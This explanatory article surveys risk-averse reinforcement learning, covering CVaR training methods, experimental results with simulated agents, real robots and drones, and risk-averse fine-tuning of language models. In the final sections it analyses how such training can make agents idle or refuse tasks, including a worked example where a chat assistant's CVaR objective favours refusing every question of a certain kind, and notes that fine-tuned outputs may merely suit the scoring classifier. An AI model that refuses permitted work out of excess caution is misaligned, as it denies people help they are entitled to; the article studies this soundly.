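Most of the guarantees above assume good data or a mentor to fall back on, but the risk-averse agents that researchers have trained so far usually have neither. They learn by trial and error in simulators, where mistakes hurt nobody and experimenters can count every collision. In some of these tests, caution reduced harm by two thirds and reward by about 3 or 4 per cent, while in others the agent learned to avoid the task.

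### Training on the tail of the return

A policy gradient method runs a batch of episodes with the current policy, then adjusts the policy's parameters θ so that actions from high-return episodes become more probable. In 2015, Tamar and colleagues adapted this idea to CVaR by using only the worst fraction α of each batch:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q_\alpha}(R_i-\hat q_\alpha)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

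Here N is the number of episodes, R_i is the return of episode *i*, and q̂_α is the α-quantile of the returns in the batch. The inner sum is the direction that would make the actions in episode *i* more probable. The update uses only the worst episodes, for which R_i − q̂_α is never positive, so it makes their actions less probable and does not reinforce the actions of any episode.

The method also wastes data. If a batch has 20 episodes, α is 0.1 and the two lowest returns are −100 and −40, then the 0.1-quantile is −40. The second-worst episode therefore has a weight of zero, and the agent learns from only one of the 20 episodes.

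A distributional critic makes better use of the same experience because it learns from every step of every episode. To choose by CVaR at α = 0.25, an agent can give one of the implicit quantile networks described earlier several values of τ between 0 and 0.25, average the outputs for each action and take the action with the highest average. However, Lim and Malik showed that this greedy use of CVaR can lead to the wrong policy. They proposed a correction, but Luo and Delage (2026) left it out of the tests in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* because an earlier comparison had found that it performed poorly.

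### A limit on the tail of the cost

Both methods apply pessimism to the reward. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, by Yang and colleagues, keeps harm out of the reward and counts it as a separate cost. One critic estimates the average return, and another learns the distribution of the total cost C. The agent then solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$$

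where *d* is the limit. High costs are the bad ones, so CVaR here means the average of the *highest* fraction α of costs. To handle the limit, the algorithm turns it into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a multiplier:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[Q_R(s,a)-\lambda\,\big(Q_{C,\alpha}(s,a)-d\big)\big]$$

Q_R is the estimated return from an action, and Q_{C,α} is the CVaR of its estimated cost. The policy and the multiplier learn together. With a step size η, the multiplier update is

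$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(Q_{C,\alpha}-d)\big)$$

The penalty therefore grows while the tail of the cost exceeds the limit, and shrinks towards zero while it stays below.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) tested this algorithm in a small maze with two paths to a goal. The short path has a cost of 2, or 20 in the 15 per cent of episodes when a guard is present. The long path always has a cost of 4, and the cost limit is 5. The short path's mean cost is 4.7, so it satisfies a limit on the mean. Its cost in the worst 5 per cent of episodes is 20, so it fails a CVaR limit at α = 0.05, and a cautious agent should take the long path.

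With η = 0.01, an update based on the short path raises the multiplier λ by 0.15, while one based on the long path lowers it by only 0.01. An agent that has tried the short path a few times will therefore face a heavy penalty on cost for a long time. During that time, staying still, which incurs no cost, can look better than taking the long path.

Pessimistic reward critics and pessimistic cost critics lead to different mistakes. The delivery robot described earlier took a crowded corridor because its reward counted only parcels and its critic was pessimistic about that reward. With a separate cost for collisions, the same robot would judge parcels by their average and take the empty route. But an idle robot incurs no collision cost, so the cost critic does not discourage inaction. Only the reward critic gives the robot a reason to move, and the reward may not be enough if the cost estimates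 or λ are much too high.

### Blindness to success

The maze comes from *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022), which used it to show how the 2015 policy gradient can fail completely. In that paper's version, the agent loses a point per step, up to 32 points, and gains 16 at the goal. A guard watches the short path on 20 per cent of episodes and takes a random payment, averaging 32 points, out of the reward. Across all episodes on the short path, the payment averages only 6.4 points, so that path has the higher mean return. In the worst 5 per cent of those episodes, the payment averages about 76 points, so the long path has the better CVaR.

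The standard method did not find the long path. At one point in training, as many as 90 per cent of its episodes reached neither the goal nor the guard, and all of these had the same low return. At α = 0.05, the quantile q̂_α then equals that return, so R_i − q̂_α is zero for each of the worst episodes and the update is zero. The method also discards the few episodes that reached the goal, because their returns are above the quantile, so the agent keeps wandering.

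Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success*, and longer training doesn't fix it. They prove that the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million if a quarter of episodes tie for the worst return, α is 0.05 and each batch has 400 episodes. They add that distributional methods for CVaR have similar limitations.

An agent stuck in this way avoids paying a guard, but so would an agent on the long path, so failing to reach the goal gives it no extra protection. The problem resembles Bennett and Niv's theory of depression, in which people learn too little from good surprises. The CVaR method is more extreme because it discards whole episodes.

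### Learning from the good episodes too

Greenberg and colleagues remedy this in two ways. They start training with α = 1, so that the agent first learns from every episode, and then gradually lower α to its target. Meanwhile, a sampler learns which conditions are dangerous and makes them more common, for example by posting a guard more often. The agent therefore practises in bad conditions but can still learn from what it did well in them.

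They reported higher average and tail returns than the standard CVaR method in the maze, a driving task and a task of renting computer servers. In sample episodes from the driving task, a risk-neutral driver hit the car in front, the standard CVaR driver stayed needlessly far behind it, and the new driver kept a safe margin. In the server task, the new agent coped with a rare peak in demand while renting fewer servers than the standard CVaR agent.

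The sampler needs control over the random conditions, which is easy in a simulator and much harder on a road. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Return Capping* that an agent that starts with α = 1 may get stuck near the risk-neutral policy and never reach the cautious one if the two are very different.

Their own method keeps every episode but caps the return of the good ones at a level *b*:

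$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[\min(R,b)\big]$$

Suppose *b* is −5. An episode that reaches the goal with a return of 2 counts as −5, and one that wanders and loses 32 points counts as −32, so the agent can learn that reaching the goal is 27 points better than wandering. Since min(R, b) equals b − (b − R)⁺, maximising the capped return is the same as minimising the shortfall from a target of *b*, as in Bäuerle and Ott's method. If *b* is the α-quantile of the return under the policy with the best CVaR, the policy with the highest average capped return also has the best CVaR. Mead and colleagues spread the capped return over the steps of the episode so that the agent gets feedback before the end. Muni and colleagues do much the same in their planning method.

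Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the algorithm moves its cap a little towards the α-quantile of each new batch. It also sets a minimum for the cap, slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. Mead and colleagues reason that risk-averse training is worthwhile only where some policy beats doing nothing.

In one of their test environments, a betting game, a player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80 per cent chance of winning. Betting everything each time gives the highest average outcome, but it loses all 16 tokens about 74 per cent of the time, so its CVaR at α = 0.2 is −16. Never betting has a CVaR of 0. Betting one token each time has a CVaR of about 0.8, so a player who wants the best CVaR should make small bets. Mead and colleagues report consistently better CVaR than earlier methods in the betting game, a road navigation task and versions of the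 guarded maze.

### Quantile gradients

Luo and Delage combine the standard CVaR gradient with a second estimate of the same quantity. CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α, so their objective,

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)+\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim U[0,\alpha]}\big[q_u(R)\big]$$

has the same value whatever the weight ω between 0 and 1. The two terms differ in how an agent can learn from them. A single quantile, unlike CVaR, has a recursive equation that links each state to the next, so every step of every episode contributes to the second term. A good episode then affects the policy directly. Luo and Delage have not proved that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point, but ω can shrink to zero during training and leave the ordinary CVaR gradient.

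They compared their method with return capping and others, over 10 runs with different random seeds:

| Task | Where the reward is noisy | Standard CVaR gradient | Return capping | Quantile gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, α = 0.1 | One square on the short path | Learned no reasonable policy | High return, but not always the long path | Quickly learned the long path |
| Moon landing, α = 0.2 | Right half of the ground | Slow to gain return | High return, but still landed on the right too often | Landed on the left almost every time |
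| Balancing a pole, α = 0.2 | Positions right of centre | Slow, but mostly avoided the noise | High return, but did not reliably avoid the noise | High return, and avoided the noise |

Luo and Delage's experiments are a useful independent test of return capping. With return capping, the agents did learn, but they did not reliably learn the cautious policy in these tasks, even though Luo and Delage supplied the correct cap in the maze. Luo and Delage restricted the agents to fresh data, whereas Mead and colleagues had allowed some reuse, so the comparison may understate how well the method can work.

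The noisy regions, however, make the reward more variable without causing harm. Landing on the right adds a random bonus or penalty with a mean of zero, and the lander is no more likely to crash there. The experiment shows that an algorithm can find a policy with less variable reward, which it must be able to do to avoid harm in this way. It does not show whether such a policy prevents harm.

### Exploring under a cautious constraint

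An agent with a CVaR limit on cost doesn't discard its good episodes, but it may not learn to reach the goal. In McCarthy and colleagues' maze, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic learned the long path in only 6 of 10 runs, and in only 3 of 10 when they lowered the guard's probability to 10 per cent. In the other runs, it took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long path and so did not explore it enough. The long path satisfied the limit, so the agent could have reached the goal without exceeding it. The risk-neutral agent took the short path every time.

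This is the hot stove effect again, except that the agent's estimates can be wrong before it has any bad luck at all. The remedy is to be optimistic about what the agent doesn't know while staying pessimistic about outcome risk. McCarthy and colleagues' agent, ORAC, judges its ignorance by the disagreement within ensembles of reward and cost critics. While exploring, it does the following:

1. It raises its estimate of the reward where the reward critics disagree.
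2. It lowers its estimate of each quantile of the cost where the cost critics disagree, then takes the CVaR of the lowered quantiles.
3. It reduces the weight on cost for actions whose lowered cost is within the limit, and increases the weight for the rest.
4. It shifts its next action a limited distance in the direction that these estimates favour.

The agent's final policy has none of this optimism. ORAC learned the long path in 18 of 20 runs (10 of 10 with the 15 per cent guard and 8 of 10 with the 10 per cent guard), compared with 9 of 20 without optimistic exploration. It also learned in fewer steps, about 230,000 compared with 308,000 with the 15 per cent guard and 263,000 compared with 425,000 with the 10 per cent guard, counting failed runs as 500,000.

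The maze results slightly overstate both agents' performance, because McCarthy and colleagues placed a small bonus reward in one corner to encourage exploration of the long path. ORAC also doesn't guarantee safety during training. Because it is optimistic about unknown costs, it will sometimes take actions whose costs turn out to be high, which doesn't matter in a simulator but would on a street.

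### Optimists and pessimists in one critic

The dopamine recordings suggest another approach, in which one agent learns optimistic and pessimistic values side by side. Kobayashi (2024), in *DROP*, trains nine value predictors, each of which transforms the prediction error δ before learning from it:

$$f_\beta(\delta)=\frac{e^{\beta\delta}-1}{\beta}$$

A positive β makes a predictor optimistic and a negative β makes it pessimistic. Small positive and negative errors of equal size have nearly the same effect. In the most optimistic predictor, the largest positive errors count about 2.5 times as much as equally large negative ones, and the ratio is reversed in the most pessimistic predictor. The policy follows the median of the nine transformed errors.

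Kobayashi compared this mixed agent with purely optimistic, purely pessimistic and ordinary agents on six simulated walking and running tasks, with 12 runs each. The purely pessimistic agent did well with a four-legged robot that falls over easily. It did poorly on the other tasks, which Kobayashi attributes to its pessimism adding to other cautious features of the algorithm and preventing exploration. The purely optimistic agent did best with a running robot that tends to end up standing still. Only the mixed agent did well on all six tasks. It also learned three further tasks in which two standard algorithms got stuck on poor solutions.

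A version with unequal learning rates, the rule that neuroscientists use to model dopamine channels, did badly. It was the worst of the five agents on two of the tasks, and its pessimistic values kept falling. Kobayashi blames the sudden change in learning rate where the error changes sign. Another possible cause is the compounding described earlier, since each predictor learned from its own estimate of the next state. Kobayashi also used settings tuned for the mixed agent. The result is therefore only weak evidence about the brain, though it gives engineers reason to be cautious about copying the brain's supposed learning rule.

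Kobayashi measured only returns and didn't count falls. A robot that falls loses reward, but returns alone can't show whether the pessimistic agent fell less often on the tasks where it earned less reward.

### What caution cost

Two papers report harm and return for risk-neutral and risk-averse agents in the same environments. The first three tests in the table are from McCarthy and colleagues, and the other two are from *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (Millard, Alm and colleagues, 2026).

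| Environment and measure of harm | Agent | Harm | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, unsafe events per episode | Risk-neutral | 15.5 | 35.1 |
| | CVaR limit, α = 0.5 | 5.0 | 33.8 |
| | CVaR limit, α = 0.25 | 3.9 | 32.1 |
| PointButton1, unsafe events per episode | Risk-neutral | 19.7 | 14.6 |
| | CVaR limit, α = 0.5 | 6.7 | 14.2 |
| | CVaR limit, α = 0.25 | 4.7 | 10.1 |
| CityLearn, discomfort cost per month | Risk-neutral | 773 | −606 |
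| | CVaR limit, α = 0.05 | 623 | −1,418 |
| Warehouse grid, episodes with a catastrophe | Risk-neutral | 2.4% | 555 |
| | CVaR term | 2.0% | 545 |
| | CVaR term and trust region | 1.7% | 436 |
| Highway, episodes with an accident | Risk-neutral | 73.6% | 27.8 |
| | CVaR term | 67.8% | 30.2 |
| | CVaR term and trust region | 65.3% | 31.2 |

In PointGoal1, a simulated robot has to reach a goal without touching obstacles or entering hazard zones. In PointButton1, it has to press the right button while some of the obstacles move. At α = 0.5, the cautious agents had about two thirds fewer unsafe events in both tasks and collected 3 or 4 per cent less reward, which is a worthwhile trade-off for almost any level of harm.

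Tightening α to 0.25 gave a worse trade-off, especially in PointButton1, where it prevented another 2 unsafe events per episode but removed 29 per cent of the remaining reward. Each unsafe event avoided now reduced reward by about 2 units, up from about 0.03. Whether that is excessive depends on how bad an unsafe event is.

These figures may overstate the benefit of pessimism. The risk-neutral agent was also supposed to keep its average cost below 10, but it failed in both tasks. Some of the reduction in harm may therefore come from enforcing the limit better rather than from focusing on the tail. A comparison with a risk-neutral agent given a stricter limit, such as 5, would be fairer.

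Optimistic exploration made little difference here. At α = 0.25 in PointButton1, ORAC earned 11.2, compared with 10.1 without optimistic exploration, at the same average cost, but both figures varied by more than 3 between runs. ORAC's advantage is much clearer in the maze, where the cautious path is hard to find.

### Cautious in the wrong place

CityLearn simulates a building with a battery and solar panels. The reward falls as the building draws more electricity from the grid, and the cost measures how far the indoor temperature strays from a comfortable range. Power cuts happen at random, so a cautious agent should keep some energy in the battery.

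The agent with the CVaR limit reduced the discomfort cost by 19 per cent, but its penalty for using the grid more than doubled. It was also hardly better prepared for power cuts, as the share of outage time outside the comfortable range fell only from 0.73 to 0.70, and the share of energy demand unmet during outages rose from 0.61 to 0.66. A month's total cost includes many ordinary hours, so an agent can lower the tail of that total without doing much about the rare event the designer had in mind. With optimistic exploration, the share of outage time outside the range fell to 0.65 and the grid penalty was about 8 per cent smaller, but the total discomfort cost was slightly higher.

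The warehouse grid shows how adding a second layer of caution can make agents timid. Millard and colleagues trained several agents in different versions of the environment. The agents shared only their critics, which a server averaged. This averaging blurred the tails of the learned distributions, so the researchers added a CVaR term to the rule that trains each policy. The most cautious version of the method also used a *trust region*, which keeps each critic close to its own recent estimates, especially the pessimistic ones.

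The CVaR term alone reduced catastrophes by 15 per cent with no clear loss of return. Adding the trust region brought the total reduction to 28 per cent but lowered the return by 21 per cent. The agents are rewarded for delivering objects and reaching their goals, so a lower return probably means they did less work. Per unit of return, catastrophes fell by 14 per cent with the CVaR term alone and by only 9 per cent with both. Much of the extra safety therefore seems to have come from doing less, as with the delivery robot.

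### When caution improves both

On the simulated highway, the same two changes reduced accidents and raised the return. Millard and colleagues attribute this to a tighter link between safety and return on the highway than in the warehouse. The warehouse hazard is in a fixed area and stepping on it seldom has consequences, so an agent can often gain by taking the risk. On the highway, the danger comes from moving vehicles all around, and an agent that avoids them also drives better. The improvement is modest in absolute terms, since even the most cautious agent had an accident in about two thirds of its episodes.

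*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) found the same pattern while varying the risk level. As training narrowed from the worst 90 per cent of episodes to the worst 10 per cent, the simulated robot became safer and more likely to reach its destination. At the most cautious setting, it succeeded in 98.3 per cent of runs and collided in the other 1.7 per cent, so it almost never avoided a collision by failing to arrive.

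Limiting harm can also raise the reward. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) limits harm with a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. The method had no violations in its safe navigation tests, and in an object-pushing task it got a higher reward than an agent with no limit. That comparison doesn't show whether the higher reward came from attending to the tail or from having any limit.

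In all these cases, a collision or a bad encounter also interrupts the task. When an agent can do harm and keep collecting reward, as in PointButton1, more caution eventually reduces its reward. A designer can therefore reduce this loss by ending the episode after harm or penalizing harm heavily, but this changes the task rather than the agent's attitude to risk.

More caution doesn't always mean more safety, even when every crash is counted. *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) varied the CVaR level of a planner that steers a swarm of simulated drones through moving obstacles. The drones consistently used more energy at more cautious settings because they made bigger detours, but the share that survived did not consistently rise or fall with caution.

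### Measures that are missing

Neither McCarthy and colleagues nor Millard and colleagues report how often the agents in the table finished their tasks. Average return is an imperfect substitute. In PointGoal1, for instance, the agent earns reward both for approaching the goal and for reaching it, so a lower return could mean that it reached fewer goals or that it progressed more slowly towards the same number.

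*DiffCVaR* (2026), which trains robots to adjust their own caution, scores such tests in a better way. It classifies every run as a success, a collision or a timeout, and reports the rate of each. These rates show whether caution turns collisions into successes or into timeouts, in which the robot avoids hitting people but doesn't reach its goal. The paper defines travel time and closest approach to an obstacle only for successful runs, so a robot that succeeds only on easy runs could score well on both.

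Other work measures only the spread of the reward. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, subtract a penalty for variance and report up to 83 per cent less variance in return. Their main test is a grid with a patch of squares where the reward is random but no worse on average, so avoiding the patch reduces only variation. They also applied the method to superconductor manufacturing, where it reduced variation in the product's main electrical property by 74 per cent, which is valuable in a factory but is not the same as preventing injuries.

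Their penalty may not measure outcome risk. It is based either on how much the agent's value estimates have moved during training or on the disagreement between ten copies of the critic that each learn from a random half of the experience, and both are mainly signs of model uncertainty. A well-explored gamble could therefore get a small penalty and an unfamiliar safe option a large one. The convergence proof doesn't rule this out, because it holds for any penalty within fixed bounds, even an inaccurate one.

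Luo and Delage left two popular simulated robots out of their tests because a policy could earn a high return while wandering near its starting point. An agent that had learned to avoid a noisy region by moving carefully would have been hard to distinguish from one that had never gone far.

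## Risk-averse robots and language models

Trials with physical robots are much smaller than simulations, but observers can see breakages and refusals that an average return doesn't show. In the trials described here, cautious drones collided less often and cautious grippers probably broke less often, but some cautious robots also refused tasks they might have completed. Researchers have also trained language models on their worst-scoring outputs, using a classifier's score as a proxy for harm.

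### Grasping

Bodnar, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping*, trained robot arms to pick objects out of a bin using camera images. They trained the critics on about 560,000 recorded episodes of real grasping. The reward was 1 for a successful grasp and 0 for a failed one, minus 0.01 for each time step.

The researchers compared several readouts of an implicit quantile network, including CVaR at α = 0.4. The *Wang measure* was the most successful. It replaces the quantile at u with the one at Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) − 0.75), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This puts half of the weight on the worst 23 per cent of returns but still gives some weight to the rest. Each policy made 210 real grasps, shared among seven robots.

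| Critic and readout | Real grasps | Success rate | Broken gripper fingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critic | 210 | 70.0% | 4 |
| Two distributional critics, mean | 420 | 79.5% and 82.0% | 4 |
| Distributional critic, three cautious readouts | 630 | 83.8%, 85.2% and 87.6% | 1 |
| Distributional critic, risk-seeking readout | 210 | 78.1% | 4 |

The best cautious policy beat the ordinary critic by 17.6 percentage points, but about 12 of those points came from learning an outcome distribution rather than from caution. The other 5.6 points amount to 12 more successes in 210 grasps, which could be chance. Bodnar and colleagues acknowledge that too few robot fingers broke for a statistically significant comparison.

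The reward did not count broken fingers, so a pessimistic readout did not directly discourage breaking them. However, the risk-seeking policy often hit the bin and objects hard, which broke fingers and threw objects out of the bin. Rough handling probably caused both failed grasps and breakages, so avoiding failed grasps also reduced breakages.

Caution was a drawback with paper cup sleeves, which were hard to grasp. The cautious robots often kept searching for an ideal position without attempting a grasp. In simulation, a policy with α = 0.25 tended to end the episode immediately because stopping carried no penalty. The real robot with α = 0.4 behaved more usefully, deliberately dropping poorly held objects to get a better grip. Bodnar and colleagues report success rates but not how long the grasps took.

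### A walking robot that can refuse

In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) gave the four-legged robot ANYmal a risk setting that an operator can change while the robot walks. The setting is an input to the policy, which trains on many settings at once. The readout is again the Wang measure. At the most cautious setting tested on the real robot, it puts half of the weight on the worst 7 per cent of returns.

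The researchers commanded the robot to climb steps at 1.2 metres per second in 45 tries. They counted refusals separately from failures, in which the robot attempted the climb but did not succeed. The counts below are derived from the published percentages, which imply eight tries per setting on the lower step and seven on the higher one. The paper's text gives these two numbers the other way round.

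| Step | Setting | Refused | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 cm | Cautious | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| | Neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| | Risk-seeking | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 41 cm | Cautious | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| | Neutral | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| | Risk-seeking | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The robot never climbed the higher step under any setting, so refusing was sensible there and prevented six failed attempts. On the lower step, the risk-seeking robot succeeded most often and failed least often. Climbing may need a committed movement, so hesitating would make a fall more likely, but eight tries per setting are too few to be sure. The counts don't show how many failures damaged the robot or could have done so.

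A simulated obstacle course showed more clearly when caution helps. The cautious robot descended steep stairs safely every time, while the risk-seeking one usually fell. But the cautious robot would not cross a 55 cm barrier that the risk-seeking one usually crossed.

Schneider and colleagues also tried to make the robot cautious by changing the reward. In one version, the most cautious setting gave no reward for following the speed command, and the robot learned to stop walking. Their own method did worse with CVaR than with the Wang measure, possibly because CVaR ignores part of the distribution and so makes training less stable.

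### A drone that adjusts its own caution

A person has to choose ANYmal's setting, but in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2022) let a 27.5-gram drone adjust its own α during flight. The drone had four laser rangefinders, pointing forward, backward, left and right, so it could miss obstacles between the beams. A motion-capture system supplied its position, and a laptop ran the policy.

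The drone chose the action with the best CVaR, using an implicit quantile network. To set α, it measured the spread S of the lower half of the chosen action's return distribution, as the average squared distance of those quantiles from the median. At each step, a rise in S lowered α and a fall raised it. These changes add up over the flight, so with the published settings the rule reduces to

$$\alpha_t = 0.1 + \frac{0.9}{1+e^{\,S_t-S_0-k}}$$

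where S₀ is the spread at the start and *k* sets the initial α. With k = 4, α starts at 0.98, falls to 0.55 if the spread rises by 4, and falls to 0.12 if it rises by 8. The drone can therefore fly fast in open space and become cautious near clutter.

The researchers compared this drone with two others, one that kept α at 0.1 and one that kept it at 1. Each made 15 real flights over three courses with artificial trees, boards and cylinders. The table also gives results from 100 simulated courses with 12 obstacles each.

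| α | Real flights: reached goal | Real flights: collided | Simulation: reached goal | Simulation: collided | Simulation: ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 10 | 5 | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 15 | 0 | 59% | 17% | 24% |
| Adaptive | 15 | 0 | 70% | 15% | 15% |

In the simulation, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 cut collisions by 24 percentage points but raised successes by only 2, because timeouts replaced almost all the avoided collisions. The adaptive drone collided about as rarely as the cautious one and reached the goal more often. In the real flights, it was also 15 to 20 per cent faster than the cautious drone on every course.

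The adaptive drone had no collisions in 15 real flights, which is encouraging but compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 18 per cent. The real flights also don't show that an adaptive α prevents more collisions than a constant 0.1, because neither drone collided. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of navigation by very small drones, reports that the method has higher success rates than fixed policies, but its advantage over the cautious drone appeared only in simulation.

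All the drones got stuck in a corner of a U-shaped obstacle, a shape they had probably rarely encountered in training. The adaptive rule sets α based on the outcome risk that the critic has learned, not on model uncertainty. In an unfamiliar place, the learned spread can be wrong, which can make α wrong too.

### Constant and changing risk levels

A constant α is easier to test, because every trial provides evidence about the same policy. But a robot with an α suited to a cluttered room wastes time in an open one. An operator who can change α, as with ANYmal, can adapt the robot to more situations but has to recognise each danger in time. An automatic rule reacts faster, but engineers have to test the rule as well as the policy at every α the rule can select.

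Liu and colleagues' rule is also a heuristic. It changes the drone's α according to the spread of possible future outcomes, whereas the precommitted form of CVaR changes α according to the luck the agent has already had. No result described earlier guarantees that the rule produces the best CVaR for the whole flight.

Other methods use different signals to set the risk level or let someone choose it. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) trains one navigation policy for many risk levels. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* selects a risk level at each step and links the need for caution to how familiar the agent is with its environment. Using familiarity would address the U-shaped trap more directly than using outcome risk. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*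 (2025) applies automatic adaptation to four-legged robots.

Training agents to be very cautious, at low values of α, remains difficult. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) trains an agent on many risk preferences. In simulated marine navigation, this improved success and safety at every setting except the very cautious α = 0.25. The paper also reports that making the risk preference robust helped more than fixing it or tying it to a signal.

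Anticipating danger may matter as much as how heavily a robot weights it. *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026) describes drones trained with a map of risk around moving obstacles, and reports flights in real clutter. Without the map, simulated drones flew aggressively and nearly collided.

### Robots that stop in crowds

A robot can also freeze because it predicts people's movements badly. In 2010, Trautman and Krause described the *freezing robot problem*, in which a robot in a crowd judges every path unsafe and stops. Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide. The robot predicts that each person will be somewhere within a zone that is 0.6 metres wide now and grows by 0.5 metres per second. After three seconds, each zone is 2.1 metres wide, and together they can block the corridor.

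Better predictions of each person's path would shrink the zones, but *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even perfect individual predictions don't solve the problem if the planner has no model of cooperation. People usually make room for each other, and a planner that ignores this will miss gaps that would open as the robot moved. For example, a robot with a 5 per cent limit on collision risk stops if it expects a 10 per cent chance of collision on every path. If people would step aside nine times out of ten, the real chance is 1 per cent, and the robot could proceed within its limit.

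Raising α might get this robot moving, but it would also make the robot take more risks around people who don't step aside. A rule like the drone's could make the freezing worse, because a crowd that widens the distribution of predicted returns would lower α. The better remedy is to jointly model how the robot and the people around it avoid each other.

Later planners dealt with freezing in other ways. *Frozone* (2020) tracks pedestrians, predicts a zone where the robot might freeze, and steers around it. It is designed for crowds of up to about one person per square metre, because in denser crowds a robot can't always avoid freezing unless people cooperate. *L2B* (2020) lets the robot address pedestrians so that they clear a path. This can help the robot finish its task without a higher risk of collision, but it shifts some of the effort to the pedestrians.

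### Fine-tuning on the worst outputs

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a *reward model*, usually trained on people's preferences between outputs, scores each finished output. Training then raises the language model's average score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Good outputs can offset a few very bad ones in that average.

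Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, apply the idea behind CVaR to this process:

1. The model completes a batch of 128 prompts, and the reward model scores the results.
2. For the first 30 rounds, training uses the whole batch, so the model can learn from good outputs.
3. Training then gradually drops the highest-scoring outputs, until only the worst 40 per cent remain in one task and the worst 20 per cent in another.

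The gradual start addresses the blindness to success described earlier. Because each batch mixes many prompts, the lowest scores come largely from the most hostile ones, so the method concentrates on those prompts as well as on rare bad answers to ordinary prompts.

The researchers tested the method mainly on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One task was to finish film reviews positively, and the others were to continue Wikipedia comments and web text without toxic language. The table gives average scores on the worst prompts. Higher scores mean more positive or less toxic text.

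| Task | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Risk-averse fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The average score over all prompts was also higher with risk-averse fine-tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning. It was 4.58 compared with 4.29 on web text, and 1.24 compared with 1.01 on film reviews with GPT-J, a larger model. Concentrating on hard prompts probably raised the average because those prompts had the most room for improvement.

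Language quality fell slightly by one measure, *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts a sample of ordinary text less well. Perplexity was 4 to 7 per cent higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. On film reviews, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 to make the model more cautious raised the average score by 0.17, but lowering it again to 0.2 added only 0.02, and each change raised perplexity by more than 1 point. The outputs did not get shorter, so the model was not avoiding low scores by writing less.

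### Scores, harm and refusals

A low reward-model score is only a proxy for harm. Chaudhary and colleagues trained and tested the models with the same classifiers, so some of the improvement may reflect text that suits the classifier. In one example, the prompt is a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved", which scored 0.69, while the ordinary model's continuation scored −1.50. The higher-scoring continuation contradicts the rest of the review, and a negative review is not harmful anyway.

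Toxicity scores are a closer measure of harm, but a classifier can miss dangerous advice in polite language or penalise text that quotes an insult to object to it. In a better test, people would judge, without seeing the scores, whether each output was harmful and whether it followed the prompt.

Chaudhary and colleagues report no refusal rate, and their tasks ask the model to continue a text, which gives it little occasion to refuse. A chat assistant can refuse, and risk-averse training could make it do so too often. Suppose answering a certain kind of question earns a reward of 1 in 95 per cent of cases and −10 in the other 5 per cent, when the answer is harmful, while refusing earns 0. Answering has a mean reward of 0.45, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is −4.5, so training on the worst 10 per cent of outcomes would favour refusing every such question.

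A single α is unlikely to suit both medical advice and creative writing. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains one model whose α the user can choose for each use. Its objective is based on the worst answers to each prompt, instead of the worst outputs in a mixed batch. A second network learns a threshold for each prompt and α. This threshold serves the same purpose as the target in Bäuerle and Ott's method.

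They tried writing α into the prompt, but got more reliable control by using it to adjust some of the model's parameters. In their tests, the single model performed nearly as well as models trained separately for each level, and also worked at levels between those used in training. Users could therefore reduce caution for low-risk tasks without retraining, but the reward model still determines which answers count as the worst.
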